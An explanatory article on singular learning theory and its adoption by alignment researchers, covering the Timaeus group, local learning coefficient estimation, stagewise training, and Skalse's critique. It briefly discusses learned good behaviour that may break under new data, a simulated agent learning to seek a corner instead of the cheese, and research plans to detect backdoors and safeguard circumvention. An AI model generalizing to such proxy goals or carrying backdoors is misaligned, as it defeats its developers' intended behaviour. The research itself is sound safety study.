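AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, including systems more capable than people. Alignment researchers learned of singular learning theory through a few personal contacts and then, in 2023, through forum posts and a summer workshop. They were most interested in Watanabe's account of how the posterior moves as data accumulate. If networks change in a similar way during training, new abilities might form in detectable stages.

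### A seminar in Melbourne

From 2021 Murfet led a seminar on the theory at metauni, an online lecture series that met inside the game platform Roblox. The four student theses appear in the reading list that DanielFilan reproduces. In October 2021 Liam Carroll wrote about phase transitions in neural networks, and Tom Waring wrote about the geometry of program synthesis, the search for programs that fit given data. Spencer Wong wrote about the algebraic geometry of two-layer networks in May 2022. In October 2022 Matthew Farrugia-Roberts wrote about structural degeneracy, the ways in which a network's parameters can be redundant.

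Farrugia-Roberts also ran a weekly discussion of AI safety at metauni. Murfet says that nobody else around him cared as much about alignment, and that their conversations helped draw him towards it.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, the mathematician who had given a talk on singular models in 2021, wrote directly to Murfet to ask how the theory might be relevant to alignment. Murfet told Filan that he probably ignored the first email, because he does not get to every message, but that Gietelink Oldenziel persisted.

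Murfet at first said no. The alignment research that made sense to him as a mathematician was highly theoretical, such as Vanessa Kosoy's and Scott Garrabrant's, and it seemed far from statistical learning. But he already knew the general worry about AI from the books of Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. He had considered it serious but not pressing, because AI did not work. By then he also believed that AI was going to work. He says he had kept the two beliefs separate until Gietelink Oldenziel made him compare them.

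He had a professional reason too. He did pure mathematics to bring discoveries forward, perhaps by decades, and that seemed less worthwhile if machines would soon make the same discoveries in seconds for a few cents of electricity. But around the beginning of 2023, he was still saying that it was not obvious to him that deep mathematics could help with alignment, or that alignment was possible at all.

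### Hoogland's post of January 2023

Jesse Hoogland had a master's degree in theoretical physics and had co-founded a health-technology company before he turned to AI safety. He wrote *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* during MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, where Evan Hubinger mentored him. He published it in January 2023 on LessWrong, a discussion site that many alignment researchers read. He acknowledged that he owed a lot to Carroll's thesis and the metauni seminar, and Murfet and Gietelink Oldenziel gave him feedback.

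Hoogland's argument depends on two kinds of symmetry, meaning changes to the parameters that don't affect the function the network computes. Generic symmetries, such as swapping two hidden units along with their weights, exist at every parameter setting. Other symmetries exist only at particular settings. For example, when a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can change without affecting the function. A network can gain or lose symmetries of the second kind during training, so its effective number of parameters can change while its architecture stays the same. Hoogland described this as a kind of internal model selection.

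He dismissed some objections briefly, answering the point that rectified linear units fall outside Watanabe's conditions with "Idk man, seems unimportant". He made fun of measures of flatness for much of the post but conceded that they are probably a useful guide to generalization in practice. His biggest doubt was whether Bayesian inference has anything to do with gradient descent. He also accepted that real data never come from a distribution inside the model, and that the theory's generalization error differs from what practitioners measure.

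### A switch between two solutions

The phase-transition argument depends on competition between regions of parameter space for posterior probability, which Watanabe's 2024 review also describes. A region's posterior probability is proportional to e^(−F), where F is its free energy. F is roughly nL + λ log n, where L is the region's lowest loss.

Suppose that a network learns the past tenses of English verbs from randomly drawn examples. One solution adds *-ed* to every verb, with a loss of 0.50 and λ = 10. Another also handles verbs like *sing* and *ring*, which change their vowel, with a loss of 0.45 and λ = 40. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for any pair of this kind:

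| Examples | F, only *-ed* | F, with vowel changes | Posterior probability of the second solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 569.1 | 726.3 | Practically 0 |
| 5,000 | 2,585.2 | 2,590.7 | 0.4% |
| 5,125 | 2,647.9 | 2,647.9 | 50% |
| 5,250 | 2,710.7 | 2,705.1 | 99.6% |
| 10,000 | 5,092.1 | 4,868.4 | Practically 100% |

Increasing the data by 5%, from 5,000 examples to 5,250, moves nearly all of the posterior to the second solution and lowers the expected loss on new verbs from about 0.50 to 0.46. If the second solution had a lower λ as well as a lower loss, it would have the lower free energy from the start and there would be no switch.

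The table leaves out two effects that change when the switch happens. The first is random variation in the better solution's advantage from verb to verb. If this variation has a standard deviation of 0.3, which is realistic for an average advantage of 0.05, the switch will typically come up to 500 examples earlier or later. The second is the bounded term in the free energy, which includes the prior. If this term is 10 higher for the second solution, the switch comes about 230 examples later. Murfet told Filan that this term mattered in the small networks his group had studied, at the sample sizes they used.

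### The Berkeley summit and developmental interpretability

In *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, Shaowei Lin (2023) announced two weeks of free events in Berkeley, from 19 June to 1 July. Lin had earlier put the calculation of λ into the language of ideals. The first week consisted of tutorials on the theory and its links to physics, streamed from the Topos Institute. The second week consisted of research talks, with particular attention to small networks that store more features than they have dimensions. Lin thought that understanding how a network builds up its knowledge "will not solve AI alignment on its own", but that significant progress on alignment would probably require a breakthrough in that understanding.

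When Hoogland first told Filan about "this weird math theory" at a conference, Filan politely wished him well. By the summer of 2023, it seemed to Filan that everyone was talking about it, and he attended the lectures.

Carroll published a series of explanatory posts at about the same time. He explained the free energy formula with small examples, showed why neural networks are singular, and then discussed phase transitions. He warned at the start that although Watanabe had rigorously proved the core theorems, their implications for modern deep learning and alignment were still speculative.

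By then Murfet had changed his mind about the theory's relevance. The stages of Bayesian learning reminded him of developmental biology, and he thought they might help to explain how structure forms in a network. On 12 July 2023, *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, by Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and Stan van Wingerden, a physicist by training, turned this idea into a research programme. Most interpretability researchers take a trained network and try to work out how it computes its answers. The new programme would follow the network through training to find the points at which new structure appears, much as an embryologist studies an organ by watching it form. Kosoy, whose own work Murfet had thought very far from statistics, later rated the programme among the most interesting in alignment.

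### Why stages would matter for alignment

Following a 2022 post by the alignment researcher Nate Soares, Murfet bases his case for the programme on the claim that some patterns in training data are deeper than others. Arithmetic explains a vast number of observations, so a network that learns from enough of the world will probably acquire it in a robust form. Developers shape a model's behaviour largely by choosing what it trains on. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people's judgements of the model's answers supply the reward. The good behaviour that developers add may be a much shallower pattern than arithmetic. If the network is later given very different data, its abilities could survive while its good behaviour breaks down.

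Ordinary testing might not reveal this. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a later position paper from the same circle, argues that two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and so behave differently on new data. Murfet hoped that the order in which structures form, and the geometry around them, would show which ones are deep and which are fragile. He told Filan that this was a motivating story without much support so far. That description is fair, because a low λ means that many nearby parameters perform almost equally well on the same data, which does not imply that a structure will survive when the data change.

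Murfet applied the theory more precisely to an older debate about which solutions training tends to find. Paul Christiano and Hubinger had reasoned about this by comparing networks with short computer programs, and some of their conclusions were worrying. Murfet objected that the Bayesian posterior gives more weight to solutions with a low learning coefficient, which is not the same as a short description. For example, the normal models with mean b and mean b³ each need one number, but when the true mean is zero, the second has a lower learning coefficient because a small error in b matters much less after cubing. He and his student Will Troiani worked out a similar effect for Turing machines, a mathematical model of computers, where the posterior gives somewhat more weight to programs that tolerate errors in their execution. A slightly longer program can therefore get more weight than the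 shortest one if it tolerates errors better. It is unknown whether gradient descent has the same bias, so the objection weakens one argument for expecting dangerous solutions but does not show that training avoids them.

### The founding of Timaeus

On 22 October 2023, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Gietelink Oldenziel announced Timaeus, a research organization for singular learning theory and developmental interpretability. Hoogland became executive director, van Wingerden ran operations and finances, and Gietelink Oldenziel handled strategy and outreach. They began with a small grant and two advisers, Hubinger and David Dalrymple. Murfet had set the research agenda but at first kept his post in Melbourne. By his own account in MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, he left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus.

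The research organization Timaeus takes its name from the dialogue in which Plato matches the elements to the regular solids. Its founders admitted that Plato was wrong, but they liked his confidence that mathematics can explain nature.

Their stated aim was "fundamental breakthroughs in technical AI alignment". They expected to find phase transitions during training, locate them in the network, and understand what each one changed. They hoped this would lead to evaluations that could stop dangerous capabilities, values and behaviours from developing. They also planned to bring mathematicians, physicists and biologists into alignment research, because they thought the field had too few senior people to supervise newcomers. They did not promise that the research would succeed.

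Phase transitions do occur in the training of neural networks, but nobody knew how common they were or whether they were a good target for alignment work. The founders named this as the strongest objection they knew. They wrote that developmental interpretability was a good investment if many of the important structures in networks form through phase transitions, and that finding out whether they do was one of their top priorities.

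A reader objected that a detector of transitions might go off all the time. Murfet replied that transitions probably come in many sizes, and that researchers would find the large ones first. He added that the programme could fail if the only transitions were a few large ones, easy to see without any new theory, and a mass of tiny ones that included everything relevant to alignment.

The founders also worried that a better theory of learning would help people build more powerful AI. They decided project by project whether to publish, and promised to set up a more formal process. Murfet thinks the danger depends on what limits AI progress. If larger models and more data are enough to sustain it, theory adds little to the risk. But if progress stalls for lack of an insight into how networks learn, the theory might supply it, and he said he would then have to reconsider.

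### Which steps are theorems

Watanabe's theorem only partly supports the phase-transition argument. It describes the free energy of a fixed region as the number of examples, n, goes to infinity. In that limit no switches between regions remain, because the region with the lowest loss already has the lowest free energy. A switch predicted at 5,125 examples is real only if the formula is accurate near that sample size, and the theorem gives no error bound for any particular n. Murfet accepted this when he spoke to Filan. The unknown smaller terms could have prevented such switches even in toy models, so researchers had to look for the switches by experiment.

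The step from the posterior to an actual training run, which moves a single parameter setting, is an analogy. In the comments on the Timaeus announcement, Murfet therefore distinguishes two meanings of "phase transition":

- In a Bayesian phase transition, the posterior shifts from one region to another as the number of samples passes a critical value.
- In a dynamical phase transition, gradient descent spends some time under the influence of one critical point of the loss, where the gradient is zero, and then comes under the influence of another. In the clearest cases the loss curve has two plateaus with a drop between them.

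He proposed looking for a Bayesian transition behind each dynamical one. For large n, the main requirement is that the later critical point has the higher learning coefficient, as in the verb example.

The network a·tanh(bx) shows how different the timing can be. If the true function is tanh(x), the zero function's loss is about 0.2 higher, and a few dozen observations are normally enough to move the posterior away from the zero function. Gradient descent that starts with a and b close to zero stalls on the plateau described earlier even with unlimited data, and smaller starting weights make it stall for longer. The loss then drops suddenly, at a time that depends on the starting weights and the step size rather than on a trade-off between loss and λ.

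A commenter on the announcement made a similar point about induction heads, the parts of a language model that help it continue a repeated sequence. The loss often drops quickly when they form, but this could happen simply because several components are of little use until all are in place. Murfet agreed that nobody had yet established Bayesian phase transitions outside toy networks, though he was reasonably confident that they exist.

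The analogy is most convincing for deep linear networks. If training starts from small weights, these networks first approximate the true matrix with a rank 1 matrix, then with a rank 2 matrix, and so on. Each step lowers the loss and raises λ, as the Bayesian account predicts. Murfet regards the two processes as the same in this case, but says that the theory is incomplete even here and that extending the conclusion to neural networks in general is a big leap.

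Filan raised the obvious objection that the loss of a large language model falls smoothly, with few visible steps. Murfet answered that such a model learns many things at once. While one ability is stuck on a plateau, the model may be memorizing the names of US presidents, so the total loss keeps falling. That is plausible, but it means that a smooth loss curve no longer counts against the hypothesis, so testing it requires another measurement that can detect stages that are not visible in the loss. The group chose the local learning coefficient, the learning coefficient of the region around a single parameter setting, which they could estimate at successive points in training.

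The claim about values goes furthest beyond what the mathematics establishes. A language model's choice between two past tenses directly affects its loss, but singular learning theory does not define values or goals. Researchers who detect a transition still have to find out by other means what the network has learned.

### Watanabe on alignment and internal representations

Watanabe soon took up the subject himself. RIKEN AIP, the Japanese research centre where he now works, lists a talk of his from 20 March 2024 titled "Singular Learning Theory, Deep Learning, and AI Alignment". In the abstract of his 2024 review, he goes further than Carroll had and states that a theoretical foundation for alignment "is now being constructed based on algebraic learning theory". He also writes that almost all learning machines are singular "and that's good", citing the 2020 paper by Murfet and colleagues,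 and suggests that this may be one of the most essential properties of brain-like systems.

Like the founders of Timaeus, he is interested in jumps in the posterior, which he considers mathematically the same as the freezing of water, where the state with the lowest free energy changes with the temperature. He considers it an open question whether anything similar happens in biological brains. He has also written that it is an illusion to think people can express their values precisely with a function. If he is right, nobody can align a network just by writing down the correct loss, and it becomes more important to examine what the network has learned.

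Watanabe traces the problem of how a trained network represents the outside world in its parameters back to *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the 1986 book by James McClelland, David Rumelhart and their colleagues that helped revive neural networks. He thinks researchers have made little progress on it since, and hopes that singular learning theory will be a first step. The learning coefficient alone is of limited use for this because it is a single number, and two networks that represent entirely different things can have the same value.

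## Measuring the learning coefficient in trained networks, 2023 to 2026

Developmental interpretability needed a measurement that could detect stages of training even when the loss fell smoothly. In August 2023 Edmund Lau, Murfet and Wei posted a method for estimating the learning coefficient around a single trained network. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) describes a later form of the method. Researchers at Timaeus and their collaborators first used the method to divide training into stages, and by 2026 they were using related measurements to choose training data.

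### A coefficient for one trained network

Watanabe's λ describes a whole parameter space and equals the smallest coefficient at any of the best parameters. Training yields only one parameter setting, w*, and nobody can search the rest of a large network's parameter space. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is therefore the same volume exponent as λ, measured only in a small ball around w* in which no parameter has a lower loss.

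Parameters with the same loss can have different LLCs. For example, the loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero on both coordinate axes. Near (0, 1) the loss grows like w₁², so the LLC there is ½. Near (1, 0) it grows like w₂⁴, so the LLC there is ¼.

The estimator adapts WBIC, Watanabe's criterion that estimates the free energy from a flattened posterior:

LLC estimate = (n/log n) · (average loss of parameters sampled near w* − loss at w*).

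The estimate is high if the loss rises quickly as the parameters move away from w*, and low if many nearby parameters do almost as well.

The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Starting at w*, each step moves the parameters slightly downhill on the loss for a small batch of data, pulls them back towards w*, and adds random Gaussian noise. The user discards the early steps, during which the average loss is still rising, and averages the loss over the rest. Each sample takes about as much compute as one training step. The pull towards w* prevents the failure of the 2020 experiment, in which the sampler probably spent most of its time far from the true parameters.

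This pull, whose strength is γ, also introduces an error, because it makes the estimator count very slightly curved directions as partly flat. If the loss has curvature h in some direction, that direction should add ½ to the LLC, but the estimator adds ½·Nh/(Nh + γ), where N = n/log n. With a million observations and γ = 1, a direction with curvature 1 adds almost exactly ½, one with curvature 0.00001 adds 0.21, and a flat one adds nothing.

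The log log term in the free energy causes another error. In the two-parameter network with a true function of zero, λ is ½ and m is 2. Without noise in the data or a pull towards w*, perfect sampling over the square used earlier would estimate λ as about 0.42 at a million observations. An error of this size hardly matters in a network whose LLC is in the hundreds.

### The check against linear networks

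Furman and Lau (2024) report in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* that the 2023 version of the estimator had recovered the true coefficient only in toy models with two parameters. For a harder test, they used deep linear networks, for which Aoyagi had just derived exact values.

Lau and colleagues tested their estimates on 545 random linear networks with between about a thousand and 100 million parameters. The largest had up to 40 hidden layers. For each network they generated up to a million observations, took 10,000 to 50,000 sampling steps and kept the last tenth. The estimates followed the theoretical values across all sizes, both at the parameters that had generated the data and at parameters found by gradient descent.

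Lau and colleagues report the relative errors only as a plot. Their main comparison uses logarithmic axes, on which an estimate 10% too high looks nearly perfect, though an appendix repeats it on linear axes. They also tuned the sampler once for each class of network size and lost some runs in which it diverged. Estimates are too low when the step size is too small and too high when it is too large. Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest LLC among the best parameters, whereas they measured the LLC at one of them. They expected the difference to be small but had no proof.

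For a small network with rectified linear units, Furman and Lau compared SGLD with a slower sampler that uses all the data at every step. The estimates agreed closely for data sets of 100 to 100,000 observations. This agreement shows that using small batches barely changes the estimate, but not that either estimate is right, because the true coefficient is unknown. Furman and Lau say that nobody can check the estimator's accuracy in nonlinear networks until mathematicians derive exact coefficients for more of them.

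Sampling theory does not yet explain why SGLD gives good local estimates. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that the standard convergence proofs for SGLD require the gradient to grow no faster than linearly. In a linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with just two layers the gradient grows cubically and the proofs do not apply. Hitchcock and Hoogland also built a benchmark from linear networks in which they could vary the true LLC within a single architecture, and used it to compare five samplers. A version of SGLD that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter performed best.

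For nonlinear networks, Lau and colleagues relied on comparing similar models. They trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on a standard set of small photographs, varying one training setting at a time and using five random seeds for each value. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower LLCs and higher test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. Singular learning theory has no theorem about learning rates, so this experiment used the LLC as a measuring instrument.

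A network with 1.9 million parameters that recognizes handwritten digits had a local learning coefficient (LLC) of about 1,000. With 60,000 training images, the formula λ/n would give an excess loss of about 0.017 for Bayesian averaging. But Furman and Lau say it is unknown whether the link between the LLC and generalization holds outside the Bayesian setting.

### Stages in two small transformers

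In 2023 Zhongtian Chen and colleagues studied small autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input. Both the posterior and gradient descent jumped between ways of encoding the input, and the estimated LLC changed suddenly at the jumps. Chen and colleagues proposed that every jump during training corresponds to a Bayesian phase transition.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues looked for similar stages in two transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. One was a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 parameters and was trained to do linear regression on examples in its input. Each input used a new random linear function, so the model had to work out the function from the examples.

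They estimated the LLC throughout training, smoothed the curve, and placed a boundary wherever it levelled off. This gave five stages for each model. They then looked for changes in behaviour or internal structure that coincided with the stages, and found them in the first four of each:

| Model | Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one alone |
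| Language | 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Attention heads that look at the previous token develop |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, and the model uses earlier context |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Predicts zero whatever the examples |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs |
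| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | The same decline continues, and more weights shrink to zero |

(An attention head is a component that lets a transformer draw on earlier tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

Similar stages appeared with other random seeds. In the regression model, statistics based on the Hessian did not show the boundaries clearly. The researchers strengthened the design by choosing the boundaries before interpreting them. But with many possible measures of behaviour, some would probably change during any long stretch of training. For each model, the researchers could identify no change in the last stage.

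The results gave stronger support to the idea that the LLC can help find stages than to the Bayesian explanation of those stages. A Bayesian switch to a solution with a lower loss requires λ to rise, but the estimated LLC fell during three of the eight stages in the table. Hoogland and colleagues note that the LLC could fall while the loss stays constant, which would also lower the free energy, but they say no existing theory fully accounts for these stages. They also had to apply the estimator at parameters that were not yet at a minimum, where the LLC has no strict definition.

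### The same prediction in reinforcement learning

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) tested the Bayesian account more directly in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. In reinforcement learning, an agent uses rewards to learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. Its regret is how far its average reward falls below the best possible average.

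They defined a posterior in which a policy's weight falls exponentially with n times its estimated regret, where n is the number of episodes. The agent's own earlier policies generate those episodes, so the data come from more than one distribution. To correct for this, they weighted each episode by its probability under the policy being judged, divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. They proved that Watanabe's free energy formula then holds with regret in place of loss. The proof assumes that no episode can earn more than the best expected reward from its starting position, which is true in a deterministic environment if the model contains an optimal policy.

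From this they predicted that training would move between plateaus through sudden drops in regret, and that the LLC would rise at each drop. Their test used a simulated mouse looking for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In the main setting the cheese was in the top left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random place in the rest. The mouse typically learned in three phases:

| Phase | Policy | Mean LLC in 25 runs | Standard deviation |
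|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, taking the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Heads for the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Both predictions held. The second could easily have failed, since LLCs had fallen in the transformers. The support is still qualitative. The researchers chose the main setting because it gave the most runs with two transitions, and in some other settings the mouse skipped the second phase. During the third phase, the LLC declined gradually in every run, although the policy hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues attribute this to gradient descent finding simpler representations of the same policy.

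The second phase also illustrates an alignment problem, because if training stopped there, the mouse would have learned to seek the corner instead of the cheese. The free energy formula implies that the posterior gives more weight to the corner policy whenever that policy's LLC is lower by more than n/log n times its extra regret. The measured difference in LLC is about 203. After a million episodes, n/log n is about 72,000, so the posterior would still favor the corner policy if its extra regret were below about 0.003. A mistake that rarely reduces reward could therefore last a long time, if gradient descent behaves like the posterior.

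### Attention heads and susceptibilities

An LLC for a whole network does not show which part is changing. George Wang and colleagues addressed this with refined LLCs, in work presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. To estimate a refined LLC, the sampler changes the weights of only one component and keeps the others fixed. Their language model was the two-layer transformer that Hoogland and colleagues had studied. It has eight attention heads per layer, and the 16 resulting curves let them follow the heads as they took on different roles. The theory provided the measurement, but it had not predicted which role each head would take on.

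Garrett Baker and colleagues then asked how a component responds when the training data change slightly. They borrowed the term susceptibility from physics, where it can mean how strongly a material's magnetization responds to a magnetic field. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, give the formula for a component C and a token y in context x:

χ = −Cov(loss increase from varying C, loss on this token − average loss),

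where the covariance is over parameters sampled near w*. It is proportional to the change in the average loss increase from C when the training data include slightly more of this token.

For example, suppose that C has a single weight w, the average loss is ½w², and the loss on one token is (3/2)w². The samples of w have variance 1/N, where N is again n/log n. The token's susceptibility is −1/N², which is negative because more data of this kind would constrain w more tightly. A token whose loss does not depend on w has a susceptibility of 1/(2N²), which is positive because more of it would dilute the data that constrain w.

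In the two-layer language model, each token has 16 susceptibilities, one for each head. Principal component analysis finds the main patterns in how these values vary across heads and tokens. The second pattern links the heads of the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, to tokens that repeat something from earlier in the text. The match is imperfect because the pattern also contrasts these tokens with word endings, and the circuit with the rest of the model.

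Wang and Murfet also cite 2026 work by Gordon and colleagues on Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. Gordon and colleagues grouped tokens with similar susceptibilities into clusters, and half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in a larger Pythia model. Sparse autoencoders, a common interpretability tool, break a network's internal activity into separate features. Partial agreement between two such different methods is some evidence that both detect real structure.

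This work is based on the hypothesis that the loss near a trained parameter contains information about how the network computes its answers. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) confirms this in particular cases by applying susceptibilities to noisy Turing machines, whose internal structure is known exactly.

### Choosing data to shape a network

Wang and Murfet use susceptibilities to work backwards from a desired change in structure to the change in the data that should produce it, a method they call patterning. With the susceptibilities in a matrix χ, a small change dh in the data produces a structural change dμ = χ dh. They solve this equation for dh using the pseudoinverse of χ, which gives the smallest of the data changes that bring dμ closest to the target.

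They first targeted the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter language model. They used the second susceptibility pattern to identify the tokens linked to the circuit. They then multiplied those tokens' weight in the training loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models for each value. With a multiplier of 0, induction heads almost never formed. With multipliers of 2 and 4, they formed earlier than usual. Models with a multiplier of 1 typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while models with a multiplier of 4 often had three.

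Susceptibilities identified the tokens that train a model to continue repeated sequences, without anyone labelling those tokens. This is more useful than the unsurprising finding that a model fails to learn this behaviour when the loss excludes those tokens.

Their other experiment tested the theory more directly. They trained transformers to decide whether a sequence of parentheses is correctly nested, but left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order. A model could then fit all the training data either by checking the nesting or by only comparing the two counts. Testing the model on the omitted sequences shows which rule it learned, because only the nesting rule rejects them.

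Both rules have zero loss on the training data, so for large samples the posterior should favour the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find training examples that should raise the LLC of one rule more than the other's. They added more examples of these types and trained 100 new models on each version of the data:

| Training data | Intended effect | Mean accuracy on omitted sequences |
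|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| With more "almost nested" sequences | Favour counting | 0.004 |
| With more "almost equal" sequences | Favour nesting | 0.497 |

Both shifts were in the intended direction, although neither the original nor the new training data contained a case in which the rules disagree. But only the first shift happened for the predicted reason. The "almost nested" sequences raised the LLC of models that used nesting and hardly affected those that counted. The "almost equal" sequences were supposed to raise the LLC of counting models, but they lowered the LLC of all models, and most for those that used nesting.

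Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes to the data were too large for a formula that holds only for very small ones. Another possible reason is that the susceptibility formula accounts for how the new data change the posterior but still uses the old loss, whereas the LLC on the new data uses the new loss. In the example with one weight, the changes in the posterior and the loss have canceling effects on the LLC, so it is ½ whatever share of the data the token makes up, even though the token's susceptibility is −1/N². A sample's susceptibility therefore does not always predict how the sample will change the LLC.

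In both cases, the rule whose LLC fell relative to the other's became more common. This is some of the best evidence so far that gradient descent is biased toward a low LLC, as the posterior is, but it comes from one small task. Wang and Murfet still call the correspondence a hypothesis.

### What became of the plans of 2023

In a small language model, the Timaeus group has detected and located the transition in which the induction circuit forms, and worked out what the transition changed, as its founders planned. The group has also learned to speed up or prevent it. The wider claim, that many important structures in networks form this way, is still unproven. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as learning to use context, to show up in the LLC of a whole network, so Murfet's 2023 worry about tiny transitions remains. Refined LLCs and susceptibilities are meant to find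 smaller changes, but so far they have worked best on structures researchers already knew about.

The safety applications are less advanced. In a job advertisement from early 2025, Timaeus listed plans to detect backdoors, predict how easily users could get around a model's safeguards, and measure how easily someone could reverse its safety training. The experiments with parentheses and the simulated mouse are relevant to how models generalize, but they do not test any of these uses.

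The same advertisement sought engineers to scale experiments up to about 100 billion parameters. By then, researchers had checked the estimator against known values only in linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) applies the approach to much larger models, whose exact coefficients are unknown, so the estimates can't be checked against them.

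## How machine-learning researchers have judged the theory since 2022

Joar Skalse, an alignment researcher who had earlier studied why neural networks generalize, attended the Berkeley summit in June 2023. That November, in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) accepted Watanabe's theorems but denied that they explain generalization in neural networks. Murfet, Carroll and others replied at length in the comments, and both sides conceded some points.

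Critics often complain that the theory describes Bayesian learning, whereas engineers use gradient descent. Skalse did not share this complaint, because he thinks gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling in practice. Murfet, defending the theory, said he probably saw the gap as bigger than Skalse did. Skalse's objections concerned the large-sample limit and the link between a low λ and a sensible answer.

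### A polynomial that favours the complicated answer

A network with 500,000 parameters can learn to recognize handwritten digits from 50,000 images, although it could also fit those images and label new ones at random. Something must steer training towards functions that work on new images. Singular learning theory seemed to offer an answer: the posterior favours a low λ, parameters with a low λ give simple functions, and simple functions generalize. Skalse attacked the middle step with a model that has 15 parameters:

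f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

Suppose the only observation is y = 1 at x = 1. The simplest function that fits is the constant f = 1, but Skalse argued that f = x⁴ has the lowest λ, because more parameters can vary without changing the function.

He was right that the model is biased against the constant, but λ does not reflect that bias. With that single observation, λ is ½ at every solution because θ₁ enters linearly. If the data instead determine the whole polynomial, each of the five coefficients adds ½, so λ is 5/2 whether the true function is x⁴ or 1. Only the multiplicity differs (11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant). The bias is easier to see in the prior. If every parameter is uniform between −1 and 1, the coefficient of x⁴ has a 1% chance of being within 0.01 of zero, while the constant term has a 51% chance.

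The example works if we replace the products with powers of single parameters, giving θ₁x⁴ + θ₂²x³ + θ₃³x² + θ₄⁴x + θ₅⁵. Then λ is about 1.14 for x⁴ and 1.54 for the constant. Murfet was not sure which solution in the original example had the lower λ, but he accepted that some model of this kind exists. He answered that λ measures how hard it is to refine an almost correct parameter within a given model, and was never meant to measure how simple a function is in itself. Skalse replied that this was his point, because if λ depends on how the model is written, a low λ does not show that the favoured function is plausible.

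One commenter thought the polynomial unrepresentative because its redundancies are much the same everywhere, whereas a network gains redundancies as its function gets simpler. For example, a network of rectified linear units with one input computes a line with bends in it. If two neighbouring pieces have the same slope, the bend between them disappears, and its position can change without changing the function. Another commenter noted that a width-4 network has a lower λ when the data come from a width-3 network than when they come from a width-4 one. Skalse accepted that real networks probably behave this way. But he said that concluding they will generalize also requires assuming that small networks describe the world well, and that the theory gives no reason to believe this.

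Patrick Forré of the University of Amsterdam objected to Skalse's claim that the theory ignores the map from parameters to functions, because λ depends on that map as well as on the true distribution and the prior. The objection corrects Skalse's wording more than his argument. The theorem holds for both good and bad maps, so it cannot explain why the maps of neural networks are good.

### What each side conceded

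Murfet divided the puzzle into two questions. The first was how a model with so many parameters can generalize at all, when criteria like BIC suggest that it should not. He thought the theory came close to answering this, apart from doubts about the large-sample limit, relatively finite variance, and the difference between Bayesian error and ordinary test error. The second was why neural networks in particular generalize, out of all the models with too many parameters. He agreed with Skalse that the theory was far from answering this. It reduces the question to why networks have a low λ on natural data, and he did not know why they do. Skalse called the reduction relevant and non-trivial, and said he could not have described his own criticism better.

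Murfet also conceded that the theory's advocates had misled people. He had met participants at the Berkeley meeting who believed that the second question was solved. Carroll had titled one of his posts "Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor", and defended the title as a way to get attention for a subject that almost nobody knew. He suggested that Skalse really disagreed with proponents such as Carroll himself, since Watanabe had never made such claims about deep learning.

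Skalse called his polynomial artificial and thought a low λ is almost certainly associated with simplicity in real networks. Both men expected the theory to be more useful for understanding phase transitions than for explaining generalization.

Skalse preferred the explanation that most of a network's parameter space gives simple functions, and that training picks a function roughly as a random draw from that space would, given that it fits the data. If so, the explanation does not need λ. But a commenter showed that it has the same gap. Let P(f) be the share of parameter space that gives the function f. We can describe f by describing the model and then using about −log₂ P(f) bits to pick out the right region. So for any model that is easy to describe, a function with no short description must have a small P(f). This is also true of polynomial fitting, so the argument does not explain why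 neural networks give so much space to the simple functions that happen to be useful.

### Finite samples and inexact singularities

Skalse's other main objection was that the theory describes learning with unlimited data, where classical results already guarantee good generalization for any model of finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension. This objection understates the value of λ, because λ/n depends on the true distribution and can be far smaller than a worst-case guarantee. Murfet replied that the large-sample formulas had worked surprisingly well in toy networks, but he considered it an open question whether they would in large language models.

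Skalse also doubted that the posterior concentrates where valleys of low loss cross. He gave the example of the loss min(|x|, |y|), which is zero on the same cross as x²y² but is not analytic. On the square where x and y each run from −1 to 1, we can compare the two losses by the share of points with a loss below 1/n that lie in the middle quarter of the area. For min(|x|, |y|), the share stays at about 50% however large n is. For x²y², it is 69% at n = 1,000 and 82% at n = 1,000,000, so the crossing comes to dominate very slowly even when the loss is analytic.

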